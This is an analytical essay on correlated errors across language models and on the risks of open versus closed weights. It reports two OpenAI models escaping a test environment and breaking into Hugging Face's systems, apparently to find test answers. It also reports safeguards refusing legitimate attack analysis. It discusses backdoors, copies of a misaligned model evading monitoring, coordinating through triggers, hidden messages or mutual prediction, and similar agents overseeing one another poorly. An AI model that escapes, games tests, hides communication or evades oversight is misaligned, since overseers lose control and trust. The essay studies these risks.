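Begin and colleagues measured the correlation between errors directly by giving copies of the same small model questions with two possible answers, drawn from a test of common misconceptions. In a simulated betting market, the errors of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.70, making the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies did no better. Across four model families, copies of one model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for models from different families.

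Preference training increased the correlation between copies, from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8B version of Tülu 3. These copies were identical, however, and derivatives with different fine-tuning should be less alike.

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a shared base is only part of the problem. It measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. For 71 models on a second leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. On the first leaderboard, sharing an architecture added about eight percentage points and sharing a developer added about seven. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

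Architecture is only a rough stand-in for lineage, because two developers can train the same design from different random weights. Agreement was much higher where the lineage was fairly clear. A Llama model that reads images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement reached 99.87% between a Google model and one from the company Writer, although the two models have no publicly stated relationship. An undisclosed connection could explain this, but the study does not establish one.

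Closed models also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a defect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that measured excess agreement depends on what one counts as independence and on which models and questions one includes.

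These correlations can have practical effects. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the gap is legitimate, since good models should reject the same unsuitable applicants, but correlated mistakes add to it.

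The critic is therefore right that a shared model can make systems fail together, but companies that build on different models get less independence than they might expect. The extra risk from a common base is the difference between the correlation among systems that share a model and the correlation among systems that don't. Begin and colleagues' figures of 0.68 and 0.40 give some idea of that difference for exact copies. For fine-tuned derivatives, the difference is probably smaller on questions that fine-tuning affects, but it could be nearly as large for a defect that fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

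### Whether a partial repair is enough

The cases of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 support the claim that nobody can find and fix every copy. But car manufacturers rarely reach every owner in a recall either, and people still consider recalls worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that removing a model from the main hosting sites creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though not for motivated ones.

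How much a partial repair achieves depends on the flaw. Suppose 600 derivatives have a flaw and their owners fix 90% of them. If the flaw causes ordinary mistakes and the derivatives are used equally, the harm also falls by 90%. If the flaw is a backdoor for stealing data, an attacker still has 60 targets and may need only one. The owners who haven't fixed it are also likely to be the least attentive, so they may be slow to notice an attack. Being unable to recall a flaw therefore matters much more when someone can exploit it than when it merely annoys users.

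The five premises also have to be true of the same flaw, and each known example falls short somewhere. Glitch tokens survive fine-tuning and are hard to remove, but they seldom do serious harm. Political censorship in Chinese models is easy to notice. A durable backdoor could satisfy all five premises, but the documented ones are in models that researchers built for the purpose. The danger is possible, and the premises are supported well enough to take seriously, but supporting each with a different flaw makes the danger look better established than it is.

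### A closed model with as many users

Open release may still be worse even if closed models also have shared flaws. If a closed model has 1,000 business customers and its provider corrects a flaw for all of them four days after discovering it, the total exposure is 4,000 system-days. If 600 of an open model's 1,000 derivatives keep the flaw, and their owners fix half of them after 30 days and the other half after a year, the exposure is 118,500 system-days, about 30 times as much. If only 100 derivatives keep the flaw, the exposure is 19,750 system-days, still about five times as much. The delays are invented, but the example shows how slow repair can outweigh a low retention rate.

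The ability to change every customer's model at once also creates risks. If the provider makes 12 updates a year and each has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one is about 11%. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o introduced a flaw of this kind. An intruder or dishonest employee who gained control of the update process could also tamper with every customer's model. The owner of an open model can keep the version it has already tested and refuse an update that looks harmful, but an owner who ignores all updates also misses the good ones.

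Casper and colleagues point out another disadvantage of open models, which is that they often pass through several developers before reaching a user, and each one could introduce harmful behavior. Closed models usually come from a more centralized process, which gives outsiders fewer chances to do this but makes the provider more important.

An advantage of open weights is that outsiders can inspect the model. Much of the research on inherited flaws was possible only because researchers could download the models. The same access helps attackers, who can look for weaknesses without a provider watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

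*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the tests they were taking. OpenAI controlled both models and had not yet released one of them. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading models hosted by other companies, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they treated studying an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, which it could run under its own rules.

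In Hugging Face's case, the closed providers' safeguards failed in the same way at the same time, and an open model provided an alternative. But one incident isn't enough to show which type of release is safer overall. Being able to run a model without its provider's restrictions is equally useful to an attacker.

Companies can also use an open-weight model through a host, which is a middle option between open and closed. They can get corrections almost as quickly as with a closed model and can still move the weights elsewhere, but they depend on the host's security and judgment.

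### Copies of a misaligned AI

A more alarming version of the argument concerns a misaligned AI, meaning one that tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users. Suppose a base model tends to evade monitoring, and hundreds of companies build on it before anyone notices. If the tendency survives fine-tuning, models that share it would be running in many places, and nobody could remove them all. The question is whether together they could achieve something that a single copy could not.

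Coordinated action would require more than a shared tendency. Each derivative might evade monitoring in its own job, independently of the others, and the harm would add up as it does with an ordinary defect. To coordinate, the derivatives would have to work toward a joint result, with each one's actions depending on what the others do or are likely to do. They would also need some way to act at the right time and compatibly with each other.

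One possibility is a common trigger. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated stock market in which copies of a language model traded alongside simple programs that traded at random. The copies had no private channel for making plans. When the market commentary was neutral, their trades moved prices toward the stock's true value. The researchers then gave every copy false commentary, which claimed that the official estimate of that value was 25 to 30% too high and told the copies to trade on a lower one. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline.

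So copies of a model can move a market together without communicating or sharing an aim. But the models were closed ones from Anthropic and Google, and whoever wrote the false commentary determined the market's direction. A planted backdoor would work in a similar way, with its designer choosing the trigger. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable pairs behaved more alike, whereas having the same provider made no significant difference.

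Communication would allow more complex plans, because derivatives could divide up tasks and respond to setbacks. Those that can browse the web or send email might exchange messages, perhaps in a form that people would overlook. But each would have to find the others, recognize them as allies and evade monitoring by several unrelated companies. A derivative that only answers customers' questions and has no access to outside systems has little opportunity to do any of this.

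Models that reason similarly could coordinate with less communication. If a model can work out what it would do in a situation, it may be able to predict what its copies would do and act on that prediction. This is most reliable for identical copies that receive identical information. Derivatives have different fine-tuning, instructions and tasks, so they would predict one another less well. Suppose each derivative independently has a 60% chance of doing its part in a plan. A plan that only needs a large number of participants could succeed, since about 600 of 1,000 would act. A plan that needs ten particular derivatives would get all ten only 0.6% of the time.

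Having many derivatives also makes a secret tendency harder to hide. If each of 1,000 derivatives has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Someone would still have to recognize the incident as a sign of the tendency, and tracing it to the base model could take much longer.

Copies of a closed model could coordinate more easily in some ways, because they can all have exactly the same weights and millions of people may use them at once. But the provider can monitor the copies together and shut them all down. No single company sees enough of an open model's derivatives to notice a pattern across them, though each owner can switch off its own derivative.

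The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A Qwen derivative on Airbnb's servers does not meet that definition, because Airbnb can still control it even though Alibaba cannot. It would come closer if Airbnb could no longer do without it, or if it could copy itself to other machines. Published weights would make such copying easier, because the AI would not have to steal its own weights first.

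Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This is a fair description of the evidence, although Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release and a lack of evidence can also reflect a lack of experiments. To test the question directly, researchers could train a harmful tendency into a base model, have separate teams fine-tune it for different jobs, and then expose all the derivatives to the same event. They could measure how many derivatives still had the tendency and, separately, whether their actions complemented one another.

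Derivatives could also undermine human control without coordinating, if companies use one to check another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research warning that similar AI agents may oversee one another poorly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a related problem in programming. In its experiment, five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many failed on the same cases. A company that wants an independent check on a Qwen derivative should therefore avoid using another Qwen model, and even an unrelated model will probably share some of the derivative's blind spots.

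### The case for open release

Technology companies that defend open release concede in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24, that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse." But they maintain that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety," because more people can find and fix vulnerabilities. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure." More than 270 organizations had signed the letter by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Many of them, including DoorDash, Hugging Face and NVIDIA, use or distribute open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

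The phrase about single points of failure applies the critics' own concern to closed models, but Bommasani and colleagues used almost the same words in 2021 about foundation models of every kind. Open release spreads out control over AI, but it spreads out the risk of failure only if people choose different base models or change the shared one enough.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that open models "may yield more diverse downstream model behavior" because people can customize them more easily. Research on sycophancy partly supports this, since models from the same base often give in to users on different questions. But customization reduces monoculture only in the parts of a model that people change, and makers of derivatives rarely change the tokenizer.

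Other defenders value open weights because nobody can take them back. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in December 2026, describes them as "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism." An activist who depends on a closed model can lose access if a government pressures its provider. A recall system that could disable every flawed derivative could also disable activists' copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists decentralizing power as a benefit of open models. It gives their resistance to control by a single developer as a reason that countries should cooperate on managing the risks.

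### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging an open model by its marginal risk, which is the amount of risk it adds beyond that of closed models and existing technologies such as web search. An analyst using their method would:

- specify the threat
- estimate the existing risk
- consider the existing defenses
- look for evidence that the release adds risk
- ask how hard the added risk is to defend against
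- state the assumptions and uncertainties

They applied the test to deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, and found that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk in most cases. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in a July 2024 report, which recommended monitoring open models and not yet restricting them.

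Adapting the test to inherited flaws means asking what the makers of derivatives would otherwise have used. If Alibaba had not released Qwen, Airbnb might have chosen Llama or paid for a closed model, and those have flaws too. The marginal harm of a defect in Qwen is therefore less than the total harm it does. A fair comparison would include how quickly the owner could correct a defect in each alternative.

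It would also have to include correlation. If analysts compare only average harm, they will rate 1,000 independent faults and one shared flaw as equally bad, because both cause ten failures a year on average. An analyst concerned about correlated failure would need to estimate the chance of a very bad year as well, and find out how many of the alternatives share a base.

Another objection is that judging a new model against those already available means using a baseline that keeps moving. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes this approach for relying on "a moving target" and on the company's own standards, without outside oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in risk can accumulate even if each seems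 acceptable by itself. If each of 20 successive releases raised the total risk by 5%, the final risk would be about 2.7 times the starting risk. A fixed limit on total risk would prevent this, but governments or developers would have to agree on how to measure that risk.

The report does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. It suggests that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. For more capable models, it says developers should evaluate the risks before release, including what others could do by fine-tuning the model. To evaluate inherited flaws, developers would need to go beyond these misuse tests by also fine-tuning the model on ordinary data, as its users will, and checking which known flaws remain.
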